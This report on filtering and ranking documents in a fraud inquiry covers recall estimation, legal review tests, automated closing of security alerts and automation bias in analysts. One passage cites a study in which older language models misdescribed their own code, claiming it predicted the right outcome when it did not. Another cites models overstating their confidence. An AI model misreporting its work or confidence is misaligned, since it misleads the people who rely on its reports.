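The filter described at the beginning passed 50,000 documents, 8,000 of them relevant. If the team lowers the cut-off a little, the filter passes 60,000 documents, 9,000 of them relevant. The table shows what other cut-offs might do, assuming each document takes a minute to read. The last column gives the number of extra documents the team reads for each additional relevant one, compared with the row above.

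| Documents passed | Relevant ones | Recall | Precision | Hours of reading | Extra documents per relevant one gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,800 | 48% | 24% | 333 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 80% | 16% | 833 | 9 |
| 60,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 15% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 9.5% | 1,667 | 80 |
| 200,000 | 9,800 | 98% | 4.9% | 3,333 | 333 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing a cut-off. Going from 50,000 to 60,000 documents takes only ten minutes of reading for each additional relevant document. The next step takes 80 minutes for each, and the one after that takes more than five and a half hours. Most teams would probably stop at 60,000, which leaves 1,000 relevant documents among the 940,000 discarded.

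Some tools offer only a coarse choice of cut-off. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, examined a commercial language-model tool that sorts documents into a few categories, such as "marginal" and "highly responsive". They found only two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them.

A filter with 90% recall can still discard decisive documents, and a case may depend on only a few. Suppose five documents are decisive and each has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that all five pass is only 59% (0.9⁵). For a 90% chance of keeping all five, each would need about a 98% chance of passing. The real odds may be worse, because people who are hiding something tend to write short, vague messages that look unremarkable.

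### Sampling the discard pile

The team doesn't know that the filter missed 1,000 documents. To estimate the number, it draws 3,000 documents at random from the 940,000 discards and reads them, which takes 50 hours. Suppose it finds three relevant ones:

- Elusion rate = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
- Estimated misses = 0.1% of 940,000 = 940
- Estimated recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 940) = 91%

This is close to the truth, but a count as small as three depends heavily on chance. A sample of this size would contain three or more relevant documents about one time in forty if the discard pile held only 190, and three or fewer about one time in forty if it held 2,750. The 95% range for the number missed is therefore roughly 190 to 2,750, which corresponds to recall between about 77% and 98%.

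A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If the team reads 12,000 discards, which takes 200 hours, and finds 12 relevant ones, the range for recall shrinks to about 85% to 95%. Even if the team finds none, the filter may have missed some. By the Rule of Three, a random sample of *n* discards with no relevant documents gives 95% confidence that the elusion rate is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 discards that limit is 0.1%, which still allows for 940 missed documents.

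Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a sample with 385 relevant documents, though lawyers often say that 385 documents of any kind are enough. When one document in a hundred is relevant, a random sample of the whole collection would have to contain about 38,500 documents, which would take about 640 hours to read.

The people who read the sample should not know how the filter classified each document, since that could sway them. They can look at the filter's classifications afterwards and reconsider any disagreements, provided they log every label they change. The sample should exclude any documents the team used to train or tune the filter.

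### Tests in legal document review

Lawyers have tested filters more than most investigators have, because each side in a US lawsuit must hand over the documents the other side requests, and the other side may object that some are missing.

In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued in an influential article that technology-assisted review could be better and cheaper than having people read everything. They used results from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched 569,034 emails, typically on topics for which 0.6% were relevant. The results ranged from 69% recall with 88% precision to 87% recall with 67% precision. People who read the documents missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant ones. In 2012, a New York federal court became the first to approve the use of a trained classifier.

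More recently, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared a language model's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a real case. The model had 89% recall and 85% precision, but it did less well at sorting documents by issue. These scores are accurate only if the human labels are correct, which the 2011 figures give reason to doubt.

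A test that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 used a separate expert as the yardstick. Two reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from an opioid maker's archive, and the expert labelled a random 1,000 of them. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, reports the effort that each review took:

| | Language model | Trained classifier with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
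| Human effort | One lawyer, 18 hours | 24 people, 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argue that the two reviews did different jobs. The language model's choice was final, but a document the classifier picked counted as found only if a junior lawyer also marked it relevant. When they applied the junior lawyers' labels to both, recall was 64% for the classifier and 59.5% for the language model. Without those labels, recall was 97% for the classifier and 88% for the language model, though the classifier reached 97% by passing about three-quarters of the collection.

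Cormack and Grossman devised the method that comes out best in their article, so they have a stake in the comparison. The method needed only 2,000 labelled documents to match the language model, and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents were indexed. If that holds for other collections, it would suit an agency that cannot send its files to an outside service. But the finding about the junior lawyers doesn't depend on that method. The classifier passed them nearly all the relevant documents, and they rejected about a third of those.

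The fraud team could lose documents in the same way. If the filter passes 90% of the 10,000 relevant documents and the investigators recognise only 66% of the ones it passes, the file will contain 5,940 of them. Readers who overlook a third of the relevant documents in the discard sample will also underestimate how many the filter missed by about a third.

The human team's own quality check did not reveal any of this. According to Cameron, the team took the standard sample of the documents it had set aside and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The check could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, and those wrong labels had also been used to train the classifier. To catch such errors, a team should sample the whole collection, including documents already read and rejected, and have somebody else label the sample without seeing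 any earlier labels.

Even the expert's judgements were an imperfect standard. When Redgrave showed him the model's reasons for choosing documents he had marked as irrelevant, he changed his mind about ten. Unless those reasons misled him, he had missed at least 10 of 83, or 12%. Nobody tested whether the model's reasoning could also have persuaded him to reject documents he had marked as relevant.

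People often disagree about relevance. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32% of the sampled documents that either called relevant. In earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite, one expert labelled the same documents twice, and the two sets he called relevant overlapped by 60% to 81%. A buyer should therefore ignore a difference of a few points between two products' recall.

### When to stop reading, and what courts require

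With continuous learning, teams usually stop when the yield falls. The fraud team might find 400 relevant documents in the first thousand it reads and eight in the sixtieth thousand. It could decide beforehand to stop after three batches of a thousand with fewer than ten relevant documents each. Ahmadia and colleagues advise against a universal target such as 75% or 80% recall, because the right figure depends on the stakes and the cost, but they want the team to write down its standard before it starts.

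A falling yield may only mean that few documents remain of the kinds the classifier was trained to recognise. The team should therefore also sample the discarded documents and look at what any relevant ones contain. A single find like the email about the house sale is a good reason to carry on reviewing, however few relevant documents the sample turns up.

US court rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and judges differ on how much proof they want. In the summer of 2026, the federal court for Northern California issued three orders within eight days:

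- **Schulte v. LinkedIn, 30 June.** LinkedIn cut down its documents with 25 search terms, then let a language model make the final decisions on relevance while people checked samples. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the court allowed the search terms and refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency.
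- **Federal Trade Commission v. Uber, 2 July.** The court ordered the company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant.
- **James v. Cerebras, 7 July.** eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a protocol that requires logs of the instructions given to the model, a discard sample at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of at most 3%.

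The first order makes it hard for the other side to show what is wrong with the discard pile, because they cannot see it. An internal inquiry has no opposing side, so the team has to challenge its own discards.

The 3% limit would be useless in the fraud inquiry. Only 1% of the million documents are relevant, so a filter that discarded every relevant document would still pass. The limit would allow 28,200 relevant documents among the 940,000 discarded, but only 10,000 exist. An elusion limit is meaningful only relative to how common relevant documents are. The protocol does have other safeguards, according to the podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger. Parties must also report recall and precision, and there are controls on using several filters in succession.

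Those controls matter because losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose search terms catch 80% of the relevant documents, and a language model then keeps 90% of those. Only 72% of the relevant documents get through both. A sample of the model's discards would show only the model's losses, so the team also has to sample the documents that the search terms removed.

English rules put more emphasis on using the technology. Mondaq's *Disclosure in England and Wales* explains that parties in the Business and Property Courts with more than 50,000 documents have to justify a purely manual review. The rules don't mention generative AI by name. Campbell's *Generative AI in legal disclosure* describes a guide that a working group of practitioners published in September 2025 to fill that gap.

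### When the hypothesis changes

All these measurements assume that the readers know what is relevant. In an investigation, they may be wrong about that for months.

Analysts who filter by hand have the same difficulty. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, traced the analysts' searches in the experiment on the Ariane 501 rocket's failure. Each of the eight analysts with usable sessions settled on a query that returned between 22 and 419 of the roughly 2,000 reports, opened between 4 and 29 of them, and relied mainly on one to four. One analyst searched for the European Space Agency, got 725 reports, cut them to 419 by date and never searched again. Three of the nine best reports were in neither set of results. Some analysts said they ought to run another search but did not.

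One analyst said that a scientific programme had ended because its four satellites were on the rocket that exploded. This was the accepted view in the first days after the accident, but seven months later reports appeared that all four would be rebuilt. The analyst had opened seven reports without finding this update, and stopped because the other titles suggested nothing new. A query about an explosion is also likely to miss later news about satellite funding.

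In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload*, Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) propose that, instead of filtering the data, the machine organise it around the relationships and events that matter in the field. For the fraud team, this might mean a display that shows every payment next to the names of the people who approved it. The director's name would then appear beside the false invoices before anybody suspected the director.

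If a team filters anyway, its readers will judge the discard sample by the same hypothesis that shaped the filter. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 relevant documents matter only because of the director, and that the filter was trained when the team suspected only the manager. It passes 200 of those 1,000 and 8,800 of the other 9,000, so it discards 1,000 relevant documents. Readers who don't suspect the director would recognise only 200 of these. A sample of 3,000 discarded documents would probably contain one of those 200 or none, and the team would put recall at about 98%, although recall for the documents about the director is 20%.

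A low filter score on a relevant document found by another route, such as an interview or a tip, is a warning sign. The remedy is to update the filter and run it again after every change of hypothesis. The team adds the new names to a keyword filter or rewrites the instructions for a language model. A trained classifier takes more work because many of its "not relevant" labels reflect the old suspicion, and reviewers have to correct them before retraining.

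The team should also keep its 3,000 sampled discards and reread them with the director in mind. Based on the figures above, it should expect two or three relevant documents that the first readers passed over. Rereading them would take another 50 hours, or much less if investigators first search the sample for the director's name and known associates.

### Documents that nobody examines

A classifier can improve only on the kinds of document that people label. Suppose the first few hundred labelled documents are all emails and invoices, and the classifier gives chat messages low scores. Nobody reads the chat messages, so nobody labels one as relevant, and the next round of training contains nothing that would raise their scores. The classifier still gets better at ranking emails, so precision rises. If the team calculates recall only from documents people have read, the figure will look excellent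 however many relevant chat messages the filter holds back.

The team can look for this by comparing what it has read with what it collected. If chat messages make up a fifth of the collection but only 1% of the reading, somebody should find out why. The gap may be harmless, for example if most of the messages come from a channel used for lunch orders.

The remedy is to have people label some documents that the classifier would not have chosen. Ahmadia and colleagues note that well-designed continuous-learning tools mix random documents into the queue for this reason. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare misses, though. A team that spends 20 hours reading 1,200 random discards will find on average 1.3 of the 1,000 missed documents. If half of the missed documents are among 200,000 chat messages, 1,200 random chat messages would contain about three. So a team that suspects the classifier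 is missing a particular kind of document should sample that kind separately, and also sample the whole pile for kinds of misses it hasn't thought of.

### Opponents and new patterns

The people under investigation may also change how they communicate. Once the manager hears that the company is searching emails for the supplier's name, they may use a nickname, send a photograph of a handwritten note or leave a voice message. A classifier that scores words has little text to score in a photograph and may give it a low score by default. The discarded documents then include some that the classifier could not read, mixed with those it scored as irrelevant.

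A rise in unreadable files, or in names and phrases absent from the training documents, is a sign that this may be happening. The team should put such files in a separate pile for people to review. It should also test the filter on documents newer than those used to build it, because a random split of old documents cannot reveal a change that came later.

Another safeguard is to rank the unfamiliar documents instead of removing them. It is easy to keep all one million documents searchable, but the team has to set aside time for the lower part of the list, and displaying a score may influence how people read a document.

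### Closing alerts automatically

All three failures are more dangerous in an alert queue, because an attack may continue while the alert about it stays closed. There is also great pressure to close alerts automatically. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to a real attack. Overloaded analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, which leaves blind spots that a skilled intruder can use.

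*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed to close alerts without losing any threats. A language-model agent follows written instructions for judging alerts, and the system revises these instructions using analysts' past decisions. It accepts a version only if the agent, following it, escalates every alert in a set of 100 that the analysts had escalated. If no version passes this test, all the alerts go to people.

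The researchers tested the system on four kinds of alert from a working security centre, and it met the condition for all four. For alerts about stolen credentials, it escalated all eight threats and closed about 83 of the 92 harmless alerts. On 150 later alerts of each kind, recall stayed at 100% for three kinds but fell to 81% for the fourth, so the system would have closed about one in five threats of that kind.

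The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. One of the later sets contained only five threats, and a system with a true recall of 55% would catch all five about one time in twenty. The labels were also the analysts' decisions, so a threat they had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless. The wider literature has similar gaps. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a few had tested a system in a working centre.

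Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of closed alerts and rebuilding the instructions from recent cases as soon as a missed threat turns up. This is sensible, but sampling reveals misses very slowly when attacks are rare. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of which is a real attack. The system closes 9,500, and analysts check 100 of them at random. If the system wrongly closes one attack in five, it misses one every five days on average, and each miss has about a 1% chance of being in the sample. The centre would wait an average of 475 days for the sample to reveal the first miss. If the system wrongly closes only one attack in a hundred, the average wait is 26 years.

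A security centre therefore needs other ways to find its misses. Whenever it confirms an intrusion, it should look back for alerts about the same account or computer that the system had closed. It can also stage attacks. By the Rule of Three, if the system escalates all of 300 staged attacks, the centre can be 95% confident that recall is at least 99% for attacks like those. The centre learns little from staged attacks about methods that nobody has thought of, so it should keep adding new attacks. It should keep the old ones too, because a system rebuilt only from recent cases may no longer recognise an older method when an intruder uses it again.

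The rule for closing an alert matters as much as the checks. In the login case, the system might close the alert because nothing else about the account looks suspicious, or because it has confirmed that the second login came through the company's own server abroad. A careful intruder can satisfy the first rule, but would have to get into the company's server to fake the evidence for the second. A centre could reasonably allow automatic closing only under rules that require evidence of a harmless explanation, with an expiry date on each rule so that somebody has to review it.

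Banks have a similar problem with money-laundering alerts, and their shortage of labels is worse. A bank's investigators decide whether to report a customer to the authorities, but they seldom learn whether the customer was laundering money. A system trained on their decisions can only reproduce their judgements about what is suspicious. Recall measured against those decisions doesn't show how much laundering the bank missed.

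Money launderers also spread their payments so that each one looks ordinary. In March, an analyst may reasonably close an alert about one cash deposit. By June, four other customers have made similar deposits and sent the money to the same company abroad, and the March alert has become evidence. If the bank has deleted it, or never looks at closed alerts again, the June investigator will see four customers instead of five. The bank should keep its closed alerts and rescore them whenever a new alert involves the same people, accounts or companies.

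## Showing relevance suggestions without steering the analyst

The fraud team receives the documents that pass the filter as a ranked list, with a score on each and a flag on some. A poor suggestion can influence investigators even though they can inspect every document on the list and ignore suggestions they disagree with, because what people see first changes how they judge what comes next.

Suppose an invoice for consultancy comes third in the list, with a red flag and a relevance score of 87. This can affect the investigator in several ways:

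- **Reading order.** She reads the invoice before the dull email that would have explained it.
- **First impression.** She starts from the idea that the invoice is false and may not move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring.
- **Search for confirmation.** She looks for signs that it is false and finds some, because many genuine invoices have something odd about them.
- **False precision.** She takes 87 to mean an 87% chance of relevance.

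Many relevance scores are useful only for ranking documents. If the team reads 500 documents that scored between 85 and 89 and finds 200 relevant, a document that scores 87 has about a 40% chance of being relevant. That chance will change once the team adds a suspect to the investigation.

### Early beliefs and later evidence

Some of the best evidence on how a first impression affects a long analysis comes from experiments without automation. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 people what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Twelve of them had experience as intelligence analysts. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches, and after each batch they divided 100 points among three explanations: a crewman ramming the powder too hard, friction, and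 sabotage by the gun captain. They also rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or contradicted each explanation.

The participants mistook contrary evidence for support, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. The bias was in how much weight they gave the evidence. The more confident they were in an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next batch of evidence as supporting it, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for people with analyst experience and 0.47 for the rest, so experience seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

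Cheikes and colleagues also describe a 1989 experiment in which pairs of Army intelligence analysts predicted an enemy's route of attack. New reports supported the two most likely routes equally, yet the analysts tended to grow more confident in their first choice. They usually recognised when a report went against that choice, but they gave such reports less weight and sometimes took them for deliberate deception.

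A machine's suggestion could plausibly act as the early belief, though neither experiment tested this. If the machine ranks the purchasing manager first, the investigators will still understand the director's approvals when they read them, but may think them less important. A supervisor who checks only that the investigators have read and understood the file would not notice the bias.

### When the suggestion is wrong

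Radiology has the clearest experiments on wrong suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested diagnostic category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

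| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap may be due to right suggestions helping the radiologists. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A working product would probably make fewer errors than 12 in 40, but its users might then be less alert to each one.

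A missing flag can also mislead. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less. In the 14 cases where it had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% unaided.

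The readers seem to have dismissed many false marks while taking the absence of a mark as reassurance. Some of the change may also come from a general reluctance to report suspected cancers when working with AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support likewise reduced sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 7%, raised specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) by 28% and cut reading time by 38%.

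This gives the fraud team a reason to worry more about relevant documents that aren't flagged than about irrelevant ones that are. An investigator who opens a wrongly flagged invoice can often see within a minute that it is harmless. But if the email about the house sale isn't flagged, she has a reason to only skim it.

Researchers disagree about how far experience protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. But each of those figures is based on only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did follow wrong suggestions,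 so a team can't count on seniority to protect it.

### Evidence from working analysts

The medical results probably carry over to investigators in direction but not in size. Radiologists in these experiments judged quickly and mostly from the image alone, whereas a fraud investigator can check a flagged invoice against the bank's records. But investigators may also face forged evidence, which radiologists reading mammograms do not, and they often never learn the right answer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* is cautious even about applying these findings to sonographers, whose work is much closer to a radiologist's than an investigator's is.

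The closest study of working investigators is *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency used a tool that starts from one serious sexual offence and ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. The UK database holds about 37,000 such cases, and the tool displayed the top 20. It also showed how much each of five features, such as distance and method of offending, contributed to the probability.

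The analysts used their own judgement as well as the ranking. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate, non-AI table of offenders' behaviour at least ten times. Eye tracking showed that they stopped reading the probabilities partway down the list but kept looking at distance and method further down. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts was showing incorrect data, an error the researchers had not intended.

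Habits varied, though, and one analyst opened the behaviour table four times in the first session but only once in each of the next two, for 19 and 11 seconds. The rankings were never deliberately wrong, every list contained at least one linked crime, and two researchers were watching. The study shows that experts can check a ranked list carefully, but not that they would catch a bad one when busy.

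### Facial recognition and the "lead only" label

A face search compares a picture, such as a frame from a bank's camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police forces often say the result is only a lead, meaning a reason to investigate somebody and not proof of who they are. Several lawsuits allege that officers treated it as an identification anyway.

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the Florence Police Department's own policy treats a face recognition match only as a source of leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his wrongful-arrest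 suit against the detective. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from suit at this stage. A court has yet to decide whether the detective relied on the match alone.

*Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026), her complaint alleges that the police used a facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

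Police in Reno face a similar suit, and their liability depends on how they trained their officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026). The case also raises questions about relying on a private company's security system. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. We can't calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many searches the police made. The count may also be too low, because innocent people who can't prove where they were may never clear their names.

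Searching a large database makes a false match persuasive. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and the database holds five million people. Each search would return five innocent people on average. Even if the culprit were always among the results, only one match in six would be right. The top-ranked face would be right more often than that, but the chance that the suspect is innocent is plainly not one in a million.

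An officer who compares the two photographs will see a strong resemblance, but this is weaker evidence that they show the same person than it seems, because the search picked that face out of millions for its resemblance. A witness who picks the suspect out of a set of photographs also provides weaker evidence if the suspect was included because of the search. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a match is a weaker safeguard for the same reason, since both may be looking at the same lookalike.

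Labelling a suggestion "lead only" doesn't solve any of these problems. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Their profession is different, but the warning they received was much like a "lead only" label.

Current rules range from general principles to specific prohibitions. UK police forces have committed to a Covenant for Using AI in Policing, which *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) describes as a set of principles. A 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, bars them from arresting anyone based solely on a face match or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

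The Detroit rule is the better model because it specifies what an officer must have before acting. A force could build this rule into its software, so that officers cannot include a match in a warrant application without attaching evidence that does not depend on the person's face, such as phone or bank records. The form should also require officers to record how they checked where the suspect was at the time, since the prosecution in Osorio's case ended over that question.

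### Judging first, and slowing acceptance down

The simplest way to keep a suggestion from shaping an analyst's first impression is to show it after the analyst has formed one. In *Beyond One User and One Model*, Wang and Kuang (2026) summarise experiments with people who evaluate how easy a product is to use. AI suggestions shown before their own analysis led to confirmation bias, while those shown afterwards helped them check their work and increased their trust. They also cite a 2021 study which found that qualitative researchers, who interpret material such as interviews, resist structure from an AI early on but welcome validation later.

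Investigators may not resist every kind of early help. Before the National Crime Agency had its tool, its analysts asked for automated support, as long as they could see how it made its predictions and kept the final decision themselves. Investigators may be more willing to accept a list of cases to look at, which leaves the interpretation to them, than a ready-made set of themes or suspects, which does part of it for them.

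Judging first doesn't stop people from deferring to an AI afterwards. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but some explained that they had changed their answer because the AI seemed expert or had stressed a particular detail.

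The second look can also make people more confident without informing them. Trainee radiologists in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. An investigator may similarly feel surer because the AI's output matches their own view, without having any new evidence.

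Asking for a first judgement is one form of deliberate friction, an extra step before someone can accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms in *To Trust or to Think* (2021): answering first, waiting for the suggestion to appear, and clicking to see it. Their 199 online participants followed fewer wrong suggestions with friction than with ordinary explanations.

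Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Investigators with 300 alerts waiting would presumably like such designs even less, and may learn to click through without thinking. Friction is therefore best kept for the few steps that do lasting harm, such as naming a suspect.

### Evidence for and against in place of a recommendation

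In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the person chooses a hypothesis to examine and the machine supplies evidence for and against it instead of making a recommendation. In the fraud inquiry, an investigator might examine the hypothesis that the director took part. The machine would then show the director's approvals as evidence for it and the weeks the director spent abroad as evidence against it.

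In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this design with recommendations. They asked 290 members of the public to decide whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of which were misleading. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time: one group saw them alone, one with explanations, and one with a tool for exploring alternatives. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

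Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three kinds of recommendation made people say yes on less evidence. Evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on how readily they said yes. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to measure this readiness separately from how well people could distinguish two kinds of case. The shift was largest, at 0.34 on the theory's standard scale, when the recommendation came with an explanation.

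A shift of that size can leave accuracy untouched and still change who suffers from the errors. Suppose an investigator sorts 1,000 genuine invoices and 1,000 false ones:

| | Genuine invoices wrongly flagged | False invoices missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 121 | 203 | 84% |
| After the shift | 203 | 121 | 84% |

The investigator now wrongly suspects two-thirds more honest suppliers, but a trial that counted only right answers would show no change. Whether the shift is bad depends on which error does more harm. If missing fraud does more harm than suspecting honest suppliers, the team might want the shift, but it should choose it deliberately.

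Participants without recommendations took longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation. Across 60,000 documents, that difference would add about 327 hours. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experts were members of the public who knew more about the task, so this is weak evidence about professional investigators.

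Showing both sides has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall, presumably because it also made them doubt some of the model's right answers.

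Intelligence agencies have an older version of the same idea, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and focuses on evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Half of the participants in MITRE's experiment used this method. Among people without analyst experience, the correlation between their confidence and their later ratings was 0.19 with the method and 0.77 without. Among those with experience, the method made no significant difference (0.30 with it and 0.18 without).

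Each of these groups had only five to seven people, so the method may still help experienced analysts a little. But a team shouldn't assume that a table of hypotheses will cure confirmation bias. MITRE found the bias in how much weight people gave each entry, and the person filling in the table still decides that.

Machine-generated objections may also help a team. Wang and Kuang suggest that the system routinely raise counter-arguments and outlying evidence, so that no junior member has to take the social risk of contradicting a senior one. They have not yet tested this, but it seems worth trying in a fraud team whose lead investigator settled on the manager as the suspect in the first week.

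### Showing reasons, passages and confidence

The evidence that explanations keep suggestions from steering the analyst is weak. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted other people's income or reoffending with an AI's recommendation. Adding an analysis written by a language model made no significant difference to their accuracy, or to how often they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations with explanations lowered people's standard of evidence the most, perhaps because an explanation works partly as an argument for the suggestion.

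An explanation may also misdescribe what the machine did. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested 11 language models on writing code to predict outcomes such as a child's risk of harm if nobody intervenes. When the prompts described the setting in ordinary language, older models gave misleading accounts of their own work in 8% of answers, nearly always by claiming that the code predicted the right outcome when it did not. Newer models gave misleading accounts in only 2 of 1,350 answers, but the prompts supplied helpful context and each answer concerned one well-defined technical problem.

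A source passage is more useful than a general reason because the investigator can check it. If the machine flags an email because "the director and the supplier's owner once bought a property together", she can open the email and see whether it says so. Wang and Kuang want every theme or summary from a language model to link to the exact quotations behind it, so the whole team can look at the same evidence.

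The drawback is that an investigator may read only the extract, in which case the tool has filtered out the rest of the document. Looking for further support may not help either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The tool should therefore show the passages within the full document and make records that contradict the suggestion just as easy to find.

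Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). This can help only if the probability is accurate. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, regardless of their accuracy. Newer models may be better, but a team should still take the figure from the tool's record on the team's own documents. In the example at the start of this section, a score of 87 should be labelled "about 4 in 10 documents like this have been relevant".

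### When analysts ignore good suggestions

These designs are all meant to stop people from following bad suggestions, but each can also lead people to ignore good ones. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls ignoring good suggestions algorithmic aversion. People who overrule a machine that is usually right can lose more accuracy than they gain, so a cautious design can make their judgements less accurate overall.

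| Design | How it can lead analysts to ignore a good suggestion | Where it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | They defend the answer they have already given | Documents that may become evidence |
| Friction | They don't bother to open a suggestion that takes effort | Naming a suspect or closing a serious alert |
| Evidence for and against | A feeble objection makes a sound suggestion look doubtful | Choosing between hypotheses |
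| Reasons and passages | One clumsy reason discredits a correct flag | Claims that a passage can settle |
| Confidence | "4 in 10" looks like "probably not" | Deciding what to read next |

The knee-scan study provides some evidence for the danger in judging first, because the radiologists often kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's right one. The results from Recchia and colleagues fit the danger in showing both sides. The other dangers are reasonable guesses, which a team could test with its own investigators.

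The risk of showing confidence comes partly from the wording. When the fraud team chose its cut-off, it accepted ten minutes of reading for each additional relevant document. By that standard, any document with more than a 10% chance of being relevant is worth a minute's reading, and one with a 40% chance is well worth it. The screen could say "worth reading" next to the figure, so that the investigator doesn't take a low probability of relevance as advice to skip the document.

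### A screen for the fraud team

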